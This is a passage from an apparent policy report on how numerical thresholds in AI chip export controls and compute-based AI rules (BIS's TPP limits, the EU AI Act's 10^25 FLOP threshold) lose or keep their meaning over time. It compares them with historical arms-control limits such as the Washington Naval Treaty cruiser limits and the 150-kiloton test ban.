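By then ordinary graphics cards were approaching the performance of the A100. BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that companies had not designed or marketed for data centers, which added a test of purpose to a definition based on technical parameters. It said it did not want the new limits to cover more and more consumer chips over time. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, was still above the threshold, with a TPP of about 5,300. In December 2023 the company introduced the RTX 4090 D for China, with a TPP of about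 4,700.

The new limits took effect on November 17, after a month's notice. Some companies had asked for longer, but BIS replied that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Specifications for the next workaround, Nvidia's H20 data-center chip for China, leaked on November 9, before the limits took effect. The H20's TPP was 2,368, just under the lower tier's threshold of 2,400. Its density was about 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have put it in that tier even at that TPP.

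The H20 had 15% of the H100's TPP, so a buyer needed almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic performance of one H100. If BIS wanted to make training more expensive, the 2023 rule worked far better than the 2022 rule. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a threshold and it still enabled China to do AI, she would control it "the very next day," but BIS did not restrict the H20 until 16 months later.

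### The H20 and the wrong proxy

The table shows the makers' published figures for the main Nvidia chips in this history.

| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |

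Once BIS stopped limiting link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 GB/s. It also gave the chip more memory bandwidth (the rate at which a processor can read from its own memory) than the H100. BIS had never limited memory bandwidth, and the 2022 rule excluded traffic to and from working memory from its definition of transfer rate.

Memory bandwidth strongly affects how fast a chip can run a finished model. Suppose a language model has 70 billion adjustable values, or weights, each stored in one byte. To produce a word fragment for one user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes and perform about 140 billion operations. The H20 can read the weights 57 times a second and the H100 48 times. The H20's arithmetic would be fast enough for about 2,100 fragments a second and the H100's for about 14,000, so memory bandwidth limits the speed of both. The H20 is therefore about 19% faster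 in this example.

The H20 loses this advantage when it serves many users at once. A chip can read the weights once and use them to produce a fragment for each user, so adding users increases the arithmetic but not the reading of weights. In this simplified example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users and the H100 at about 295, so a large service gets much more output from an H100. Real systems also have to read a stored record of each user's conversation. When conversations are long, this reading limits the H100 too, which narrows the gap.

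The 2023 rule was aimed at training, for which TPP was a reasonable proxy. TPP became a worse proxy with the reasoning models that appeared from September 2024. Companies began to make models more capable by having them write more. Developers also train these models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts, so part of the training now consists of running the model. As a result, a chip that was poor at training by 2023 methods became more useful, even though its design had not changed.

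In December 2024, BIS restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that surrounds an AI processor, using a new measure of bandwidth per square millimeter. But it exempted memory already packaged with a processor, so Chinese companies could still buy it inside an H20.

### 2025: national quotas, a letter and a reversal

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the diffusion rule, divided countries into three groups and gave most countries in the middle group a quota of about 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), one exception for smaller orders allowed a single recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, outside the quotas. The rule also restricted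 exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not if the best openly available model was more powerful, so the control would have adjusted as open models improved.

Companies were supposed to comply with the diffusion rule from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes uncertainty in the meantime about which parts still applied. The rule therefore gives no evidence of how well its thresholds would have lasted.

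A day after the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published a rule for foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC had made more than two million processor dies that Huawei obtained through intermediaries. The rule required foundries to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted data-center chip unless they could show otherwise, for example because it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A foundry can estimate the transistor count from the design, but it may not know how fast the finished product will be.

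On April 9, 2025, BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. A letter to a single company takes effect without a published rule. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement began, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

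In July the administration reversed its April decision on Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia said officials had assured it of licenses, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to trade talks over Chinese magnets. The chip had not changed since April, so the pace of technology was not a reason for the reversal. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

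Nvidia was also working on a stronger chip for China, the B30A, with about half the processing power of its B300. That would have given it a TPP of about 30,000, more than 12 times the H20's. In November 2025 the White House refused to allow its sale there. A month later President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the older H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

### January 2026: limits fitted to named chips

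BIS put the H200 decision into the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. Companies still needed a license for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. But BIS would now consider applications for China case by case, and no longer presume that it would refuse them, if the chip had

- a TPP below 21,000, and
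- a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s, which, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains, is the combined rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory.

BIS had thus added the measure that the H20 had shown to be missing. The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of eligible chips. AMD's published speed for the MI325X, about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, gives it a TPP of roughly 20,900, less than half a percent below the threshold of 21,000. Its memory bandwidth is 6,000 GB/s. The rule gives no military or technical reason for stopping at 21,000. The simplest explanation is that officials decided which chips already on sale to allow, then chose round numbers just above their specifications.

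BIS also made it harder for companies to design a chip around the new limits. To qualify, a chip had to be on sale in the United States already when BIS published the rule, which excluded chips made only for China, such as the A800 and the H20. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what the company had shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to check samples from each shipment, so officials no longer depended entirely on the manufacturer's claims.

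The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which the government had restricted nine months earlier. Raising the threshold from 4,800 to 21,000 was partly a correction for technical progress, since by January Nvidia had presented the much faster Rubin. But the government had also changed its mind about whether selling chips to China helped or harmed the United States, which the thresholds alone do not show.

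### November 2026: rented computing

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad that it could not buy. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS knew about the problem by October 2023, when it asked cloud companies to comment on possible rules, and it acted 37 months later.

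The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter anywhere in the world needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license.

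The number of chips this represents depends heavily on their age:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 | Equivalent equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 servers of eight chips |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 | 2.8 racks of 72 chips |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 | 1.2 racks of 72 chips |

The B300's figure uses its 4-bit speed, which gives the highest TPP. For Rubin, Nvidia also advertises a faster 4-bit speed for running trained models. If BIS counted that speed, a single rack would have a total TPP of 14.4 million and exceed the threshold.

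As chips improve, fewer of them will be needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP, so more small customers will exceed the limit. Better software will also let customers who stay below it do more. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours, which 758 H200s, with the same TPP per chip, could supply in about five months. If training has become more efficient at the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, developers could now reach the same level of performance on those H200s in about three weeks.

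To try to keep operators from avoiding the limit by dividing a large customer's work among several sites, BIS also applies it across "linked data centers," which share work over a network as if they were one facility. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether BIS would combine their sites and whether to separate computing for Chinese customers from the rest. It also suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of combining sites. BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027.

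Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that the rule also requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Six days after the rule took effect, Stan relayed in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (2026) a Bloomberg report that data centers in Asia were seeking American customers for their capacity. This suggests the rule has reduced Chinese demand, but a week of prices is weak evidence.

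### How well BIS kept up

BIS and other parts of the government changed the controls eight times in the 49 months after the first rule. The table counts the diffusion and foundry rules as one change.

| Date | Change | Main limit | Chips concerned | Months since last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2022 | First limits | TPP of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | A100 and H100 restricted; A800 and H800 followed | – |
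| Oct. 2023 | Density replaces links | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with density of 5.92 | A800 and H800 restricted; H20 followed | 12 |
| Apr. 2024 | Corrections | Unchanged | – | 6 |
| Dec. 2024 | Limit on separate memory | 2 GB/s per square millimeter | Memory stacks, but not those inside the H20 | 8 |
| Jan. 2025 | Diffusion and foundry rules | National quotas in TPP; 30 billion transistors | Advanced chips worldwide | 1 |
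| Apr. 2025 | License letter | The H20's memory or link bandwidth | H20 restricted | 3 |
| July 2025 | Reversal | – | H20 allowed with a license | 3 |
| Jan. 2026 | Case-by-case review | TPP below 21,000 and memory below 6,500 GB/s | H200 and MI325X eligible | 6 |
| Nov. 2026 | Data-center rule | Aggregate TPP of 12,000,000 | Restricted chips that Chinese companies rent | 10 |

In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) corrected errors in the previous October's rules, including wrong cross-references. Even an agency acting alone can make mistakes when it writes complicated definitions quickly.

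The threshold of 4,800 is the only part of the 2022 definition that has lasted. It was just below the A100's TPP in 2022 and is now about a twenty-ninth of Rubin's. It would be badly out of date if BIS wanted to restrict only the most advanced chips. It still makes sense if BIS wants to know about every sale to China of a chip good enough to train a large model, because an A100 is no worse at that than it was in 2022. BIS has kept 4,800 as the point at which a chip needs a license and used other numbers to decide which licenses to grant. The revisions have therefore dealt more with what to measure and whom to refuse than with the original number.

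The early limits failed mainly because Nvidia designed chips to fit under them, not because of technical progress. The A800 and the H20 appeared within weeks of the rules they avoided, far too soon for a new generation of chips. Nvidia took existing designs and reduced whatever BIS had measured, much as navies built cruisers to the limits of the Washington treaty. A definition that nobody had an interest in avoiding would have lasted longer, even with the same rate of progress.

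BIS did not need other governments' consent, although in 2022 it promised to replace its limits if an international export control group adopted limits of its own. Even so, it was slow to close gaps. The A800 remained on sale for about a year after Nvidia confirmed it, and the H20's specifications leaked 17 months before BIS restricted it. Officials had to notice that a measure no longer worked, agree on another and decide how much trade to give up, which probably took longer than writing the rule. Members of a treaty would have to do the same and also agree with each other.

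Export controls are an imperfect comparison for an arms treaty, because China never accepted them and has strong reasons to get around them. Treaty members accept their limits voluntarily and may want them to work, and inspectors could visit their data centers. But a government that designs its weapons to stay just under a treaty's threshold would have more to gain than Nvidia had when it designed chips to fit under the export limits.

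Several of the changes also responded to politics more than to technology. The administration abandoned the diffusion rule after companies and allies objected, and allowed the H20 again during a trade dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS, with writing the November 2026 rule. Counting revisions therefore overstates how quickly technology made the limits obsolete.

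### Did the limits hold back China anyway?

Supporters of the controls can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that imperfect limits worked. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that China has received only about a tenth of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026), a blog post by a data-center contractor, puts China's expected output for 2026 at the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s. It also cites an analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimating that importing 850,000 H200s on top of domestic production would roughly triple China's supply.

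Chinese developers have also complained of the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. His statement is better evidence than most because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy, and DeepSeek had already shown how much it could do with the H800.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years and that the controls had encouraged Chinese rivals. Huang is not a neutral judge, since Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, but his concern about rivals is reasonable. If Huawei learns to make good chips sooner because Chinese customers have no alternative, the controls could eventually become less effective. Smuggling also weakens the controls.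 The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

It is hard to tell how much of China's shortage comes from the TPP limits. The United States and its allies also restrict the machines that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips, and these controls explain much of Huawei's low output. Since summer 2025, Beijing has also discouraged purchases of some Nvidia chips that Washington would allow. Even without controls, China might have bought less computing capacity than the United States, because American cloud companies had far larger budgets.

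The limits probably slowed China, because the chips they kept out were much better than anything Chinese companies could make in quantity. The gap was large enough that BIS could use an imperfect measure for a year or more and still deny buyers valuable chips. If Chinese factories catch up, export thresholds will have much less effect wherever BIS sets them.

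## When a numerical limit loses its meaning and when it keeps it

BIS has kept its 4,800 TPP threshold since 2022 but changed most of the numbers around it. Whether a treaty could keep a figure for longer depends on how the figure's meaning drifts. Drift has different causes, and correcting one kind can make another worse.

| What happens | Example | Usual correction |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods bring a dangerous ability below the limit | Training compute | Lower the limit |
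| Ordinary products grow past the limit | Desktop computers in 1999 | Raise the limit |
| People get the same result from something the rule does not measure | The H20 chip's memory bandwidth | Measure something else |
| Designers stop just short of the limit | Cruisers of the 1920s | Set the limit well below the real danger |

Designers can get around a limit without any technical progress by staying just below it or switching to something it does not measure. Nvidia did both within weeks. Better methods and products take longer to undermine a limit, and researchers have tried to estimate how long.

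### What a fixed compute limit is worth after *t* years

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above a fixed number of operations, and the compute needed to reach any given ability halves every *h* years. After *t* years, a run exactly at the limit is worth

2^(t/h)

times as much as on the day governments set it. A developer who obeys the treaty can then build a model that would once have taken that many times the permitted compute.

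Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the required compute falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, *h* is about 0.3 years, or 3.6 months. The table also includes an estimate of 2.8-fold a year for 2012 to 2023 and a more recent estimate of sixfold a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Value of a run at the limit after 2 years | After 10 years |
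|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | × 4 | × 1,000 |
| 2.8-fold | 8 months | × 8 | × 33,000 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | × 36 | × 60 million |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | × 100 | × 10 billion |
| 50-fold | 2.1 months | × 2,500 | × 10^17 |

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that a model's ability *C* depends on its training compute *F* and on the quality of its software and data, *b*:

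C = k ln F + b

To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within each of three Llama families, since Meta had trained each family with a single recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But *k* came from only 12 models, and the newest family alone would give about twentyfold a year. The full range was from no gain to fiftyfold.

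Some estimates are higher still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracked the least compute that any model had yet needed to reach a given score. This is probably the best measure for a treaty, because a violator would copy the most efficient method available. For models from 2023 to 2025, that compute fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the analysis combined the results for different scores. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt AI development, so it has a stake in the question. At the low end, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derived a rate of about 3.5-fold a year from METR's time horizons, using only two model families.

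The two-year column is uncertain but usable. Even on its most cautious estimate, a developer who stays within the limit could do four times as much by the time the CCW's experts report in 2028. The ten-year column is not a forecast, because progress would have to slow long before it produced a ten-billionfold gain. With that gain, a model that now takes 10^25 operations to train would take 10^15, which a single H200 chip performs in about a second.

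Efficiency progress may already be slower than the best guess suggests. Epoch AI points out that at tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Better training data may explain much of the difference in efficiency. The transformer may explain another part. In one comparison, its advantage over its predecessor grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16.

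*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that growing compute budgets, more than the passage of time, may have driven most of the measured algorithmic gains. If so, a treaty that stopped budgets from growing would also slow the rate at which its own numerical limit loses meaning. Nobody has tested this at the scale of today's largest models.

Negotiators could also leave a margin. If they set the limit *m* times lower than the compute that a dangerous model now needs, the margin lasts

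t = h × log₂(m)

years. A tenfold margin lasts one year if *h* is 3.6 months and about 2.2 years if it is eight months. A hundredfold margin lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one, and it would bring far more harmless civilian work under the treaty.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, concludes that governments would have to keep lowering a compute limit. Inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, perhaps eventually down to a single consumer graphics card. Barnett therefore expects that a ban meant to last more than a few months would also have to restrict research into more efficient training. Such a treaty would be much more intrusive than one that only set a numerical limit, and harder for states to verify.

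### Time horizons over two years and over ten

The latest estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon is also 3.6 months, but it measures growth in ability, not the fall in costs. At this rate, the horizon would double 6.7 times over the two years that the CCW parties have given their experts, growing about a hundredfold. Models that can now finish a task that takes a person a working week could then finish one that takes about two years. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, the horizon would grow only about thirteenfold, to roughly a quarter of a year.

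These two answers already differ by a factor of almost eight. After ten years at the faster rate, models would have a horizon of about 200 million years of one person's work. The scale depends on timing how long people take to do tasks, and no one could time a task that long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) already relies mostly on estimated times for tasks longer than eight hours.

The trend can also change without much warning. Ho and colleagues found that someone who extrapolated the trend in September 2024 would have underestimated progress over the following year, because reasoning models were about to appear. The rate of improvement on their scale had roughly doubled in April 2024. Such changes are hard to identify even with hindsight. When they ran their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time.

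A slowdown is just as possible, since training compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), continuing the trend until 2030 would take roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today, but at its recent pace, new chip capacity would grow only about a hundredfold in five years. AI that speeds up AI research could instead push progress above today's trend. A negotiator can plan for a large change by 2028 but has no good basis for choosing a number for 2036.

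### Training-compute thresholds in law

Civilian AI rules already use thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test it for dangers and report serious incidents. The act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required American companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure in a law on frontier models later that year.

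When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in late 2023, very few models were above it. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, the best known of them, at 2.1 × 10^25. Its list, *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, includes 33 models at or above the threshold and 22 more that may be. Only two have estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The list stops around the middle of 2025, so the present totals must be higher. Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months.

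Epoch AI had to estimate many of these figures from test scores. When its researchers checked the method against models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by as much as a factor of five. That is accurate enough for a survey but much too imprecise for accusing a government of breaking a treaty, and a government would have more reason than a company to hide the details.

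EU legislators expected the number to become outdated. Article 51 of the act, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without a new law. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief member states on an update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. By April, Bertuzzi found, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one. The figure was still 10^25 in September 2026, when *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed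 such rules.

One reason for the delay may be that the threshold has become too low for one purpose and too high for another. France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare their own companies the extra duties. If the compute used to train the largest models has grown fivefold a year, a threshold meant to cover only those models should have risen in three years from 10^25 to about 1.25 × 10^27. A threshold meant to cover every model as capable as those the negotiators worried about in 2023 should have fallen to 10^22, if the compute needed has dropped tenfold a year. That is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. These figures differ by a factor of 125,000, and the Commission could not choose between them by measuring more accurately.

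### Getting more from a model below the threshold

A developer can also make a model more capable in ways that a count of training operations misses. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher." Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with staff of Google DeepMind, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute. At an *h* of 3.6 months, a reduction of that size equals about 18 months of ordinary progress. Regulators who count only the student's training leave out the much larger amount of compute used to train the teacher.

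Some kinds of training also add far more ability per operation than others. OpenAI probably built its first large reasoning model, o1, on GPT-4o, and Epoch AI thinks the additional training took less than a tenth of the original compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Using the same compute for more of the original training would have changed very little. A company could therefore stop the original training at nine-tenths of a compute threshold and use the last tenth for this kind of additional training.

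The definition of "training" therefore matters as much as the number. The EU counts work meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so an army that downloaded an open-weight model and adapted it to military work would do very little training of its own.

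A developer can also use compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari suggests that an ability that requires 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in one that works this way, though these numbers are illustrative. None of the three regimes Ansari compares, in the EU, the United States and Britain, attaches any duty to compute used this way. Armed forces may find this approach especially attractive, because a planning staff or a cyber unit with one important problem can use far more compute on each answer than a company with millions of customers.

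A treaty might instead limit the compute used to run models. Ansari rated twenty methods for monitoring or controlling this compute. Companies already use the basic technology for fifteen of them, but Ansari judged none adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. Barnett is a little more hopeful if dangerous abilities appear only when a model uses a great deal of compute. Those abilities may then be confined to large data centers, which inspectors could already be watching.

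### The defense that thresholds are only a first filter

Defenders of training-compute thresholds mostly accept these weaknesses but reply that the number only has to select models for a closer look. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a threshold as a trigger for reporting and testing. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers add that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, that auditors can check the amount later, and that it is comparable between companies. No test of ability has all these advantages. The threshold is also just one of several ways to identify a risky model in the EU, though *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls it the most concrete.

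This is a good answer to the complaint that too many ordinary models now exceed the threshold. The developer of a harmless model above it has to do some testing and paperwork, and regulators can raise the threshold if the burden grows too large. It is a much weaker answer when dangerous models fall below the threshold, because nobody examines them. A regulator can still catch some of them using other information, such as public test results or the number of people using a model.

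An arms treaty would have few such sources. A filter also needs a second stage, which for a military model would mean letting a rival's inspectors test it. States willing to accept such tests could probably write a better treaty than one based on compute. If states refused the tests, the compute threshold would have to separate permitted models from prohibited ones by itself, a use that even its defenders do not recommend.

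### Computers that outgrew their export limits

American officials had the same problem with ordinary computers in the 1990s. They measured a computer's speed by its *composite theoretical performance*, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in 1994 they raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. From January 1996 they sorted countries into tiers. The table shows the speeds above which exporters needed a license to ship computers to about 50 countries in the third tier, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

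| Announced | Military users (MTOPS) | Civilian users (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for military users rose 95-fold in about six years, doubling roughly every 11 months. Nearly all of that increase came after the middle of 1999. Until then, the government had not changed the limits for almost four years, while desktop computers caught up with them. In 1999, the export rules treated Apple's new Power Mac G4 as a supercomputer, and Apple joked about this in an advertisement that showed tanks around the machine. Congress had slowed the corrections by requiring 180 days' notice before some of them took effect.

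Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart had explained when such a limit makes sense in a 1995 Stanford study, which the government used to set the tiers. There have to be military problems that need a fast computer, and computers that fast have to be rare enough to control. A workable threshold lies between the speed of machines anyone can buy and the speed those problems require. By 2000, the machines anyone could buy had become fast enough to close much of that gap. Buyers could also connect many cheap computers to do the work of a restricted one, which the MTOPS rating of a single machine did not reflect. That December, Congress's audit office concluded that the control system was ineffective.

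In 2006 BIS replaced the measure with *adjusted peak performance*, the weighted teraflops that Wassenaar members had adopted. It counts only high-precision calculations and gives the vector processors of traditional supercomputers three times the weight of ordinary processors. The change was meant to target the machines that mattered, but the members had to keep raising the new threshold too.

Ordinary computers reached the limits because they improved, while the computing needed for dangerous work hardly changed. The calculations needed to design a nuclear weapon did not become a hundred times easier between 1996 and 2002, and the United States had designed much of its own arsenal on computers slower than the limits. With AI, both may be changing, since ordinary models use more compute every year and dangerous ones may need less.

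### Cruisers built to the limit

The numerical limits in the Washington Naval Treaty changed what countries built. Scharre and Lamberth note that the five powers wanted above all to avoid an expensive race, and they capped the total tonnage of their battleships. They did not cap the number of cruisers, but had to define them so that nobody could build a battleship and call it a cruiser. They settled on a displacement of no more than 10,000 tons and guns no larger than 8 inches. Britain had a few new cruisers of nearly that size and wanted to keep them.

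Most cruisers of the First World War had been much smaller. British ones typically displaced 4,000 to 5,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. After 1922 all five navies began building "treaty cruisers" of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, because none wanted its cruisers to meet larger ones. Some governments also cheated. Italy's Zara class was more than 1,000 tons over the limit, and several Japanese ships also exceeded it.

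In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan limited the number of cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches. Japan then designed the Mogami class with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches, and in 1939 began replacing them with 8-inch guns. The United States answered the Mogami with large cruisers that carried fifteen 6-inch guns.

None of this happened because the number had become outdated. A 10,000-ton cruiser was as powerful in 1930 as the negotiators could have expected in 1922. They had meant the figure as a ceiling, but writing it down also gave each navy a good idea of what its rivals would build. A treaty that allowed military models up to a certain amount of training compute might have the same effect, since any government that stopped below the limit would have to assume that others had not.

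### Limits that lasted

Some numerical limits have kept their meaning for decades. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Both observed the limit from 1976, but the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. The definition still worked after the 16-year delay because a 150-kiloton explosion released as much energy in 1990 as it had in 1974.

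The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to measure nuclear tests against the 150-kiloton limit. They estimated yields from seismic waves, which travel more strongly through the hard rock under the main Soviet site than through the rock in Nevada. A 150-kiloton Soviet explosion could therefore look several times as large to an analyst who used the Nevada formula. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of likely violations. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit once the estimates accounted for geology. That year each side also measured an explosion at the other's site. Better instruments settled the dispute without a change to the limit.

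The INF Treaty's range band, from 500 to 5,500 kilometers, kept its meaning for as long as the treaty lasted because the distances between Russia and western Europe stayed the same. The treaty collapsed over a missile that the United States believed could fly farther than 500 kilometers, and both sides understood that such a range would violate the treaty.

The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states by date, as those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five states had done so, the last being China in October 1964. No later test or invention can change that list, so India, which exploded its first device in 1974, still cannot join the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state.

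### Does a number last because it measures something fixed?

These cases suggest that a numerical limit lasts when it measures the harm itself, as a limit in kilotons does, or a fixed fact such as a distance or a past event. It loses its meaning when it is based on the current level of a technology that keeps improving, such as the speed of a good computer. This explanation works fairly well, but there are counterexamples on both sides.

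A limit stated in a physical unit can still lose its meaning when weapons change. In the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, governments renounced explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams in wars among themselves. They chose that weight to separate the rifle bullets of the time, which hit one soldier, from artillery shells. In the First World War, air forces found small explosive rounds useful against aircraft, and armies have since fired great numbers of them from automatic cannons.

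Missile exporters have a similar difficulty. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a political arrangement founded in 1987, apply their strictest rules to missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. A simple nuclear warhead weighed 500 kilograms, so the figure corresponded to a real danger. But designers soon aimed just below the limit. India and Russia advertised their BrahMos cruise missile with a range of 290 kilometers. Large surveillance drones later exceeded the threshold, and in 2020 the United States decided to apply more lenient rules to the slower ones. The members have still kept the number for almost 40 years.

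Even the successful limits, whose numbers kept their meaning, did less than they seem to have done, because the activity that had worried people continued in forms they didn't cover. Many supporters of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests had hoped that it would hinder the development of powerful new warheads. But in 1983 the United States began producing the B83 bomb, with a yield of up to 1.2 megatons, eight times the limit. Its designers tested it at lower yields and calculated how it would perform at full yield. The INF Treaty covered only missiles launched from the ground, so Russian warships in the Caspian Sea did not violate it in October 2015 when they fired cruise missiles at targets in Syria about 1,500 kilometers away.

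The NPT's cut-off date still does what its drafters intended, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea now have nuclear weapons. The drafters wanted to deny the status of nuclear-weapon state to any country that built a bomb later, and the treaty does not give it to those four. The date works because it sorts countries rather than weapons. A cut-off date for AI could exempt old models from a new rule, but it could not identify which later models were dangerous.

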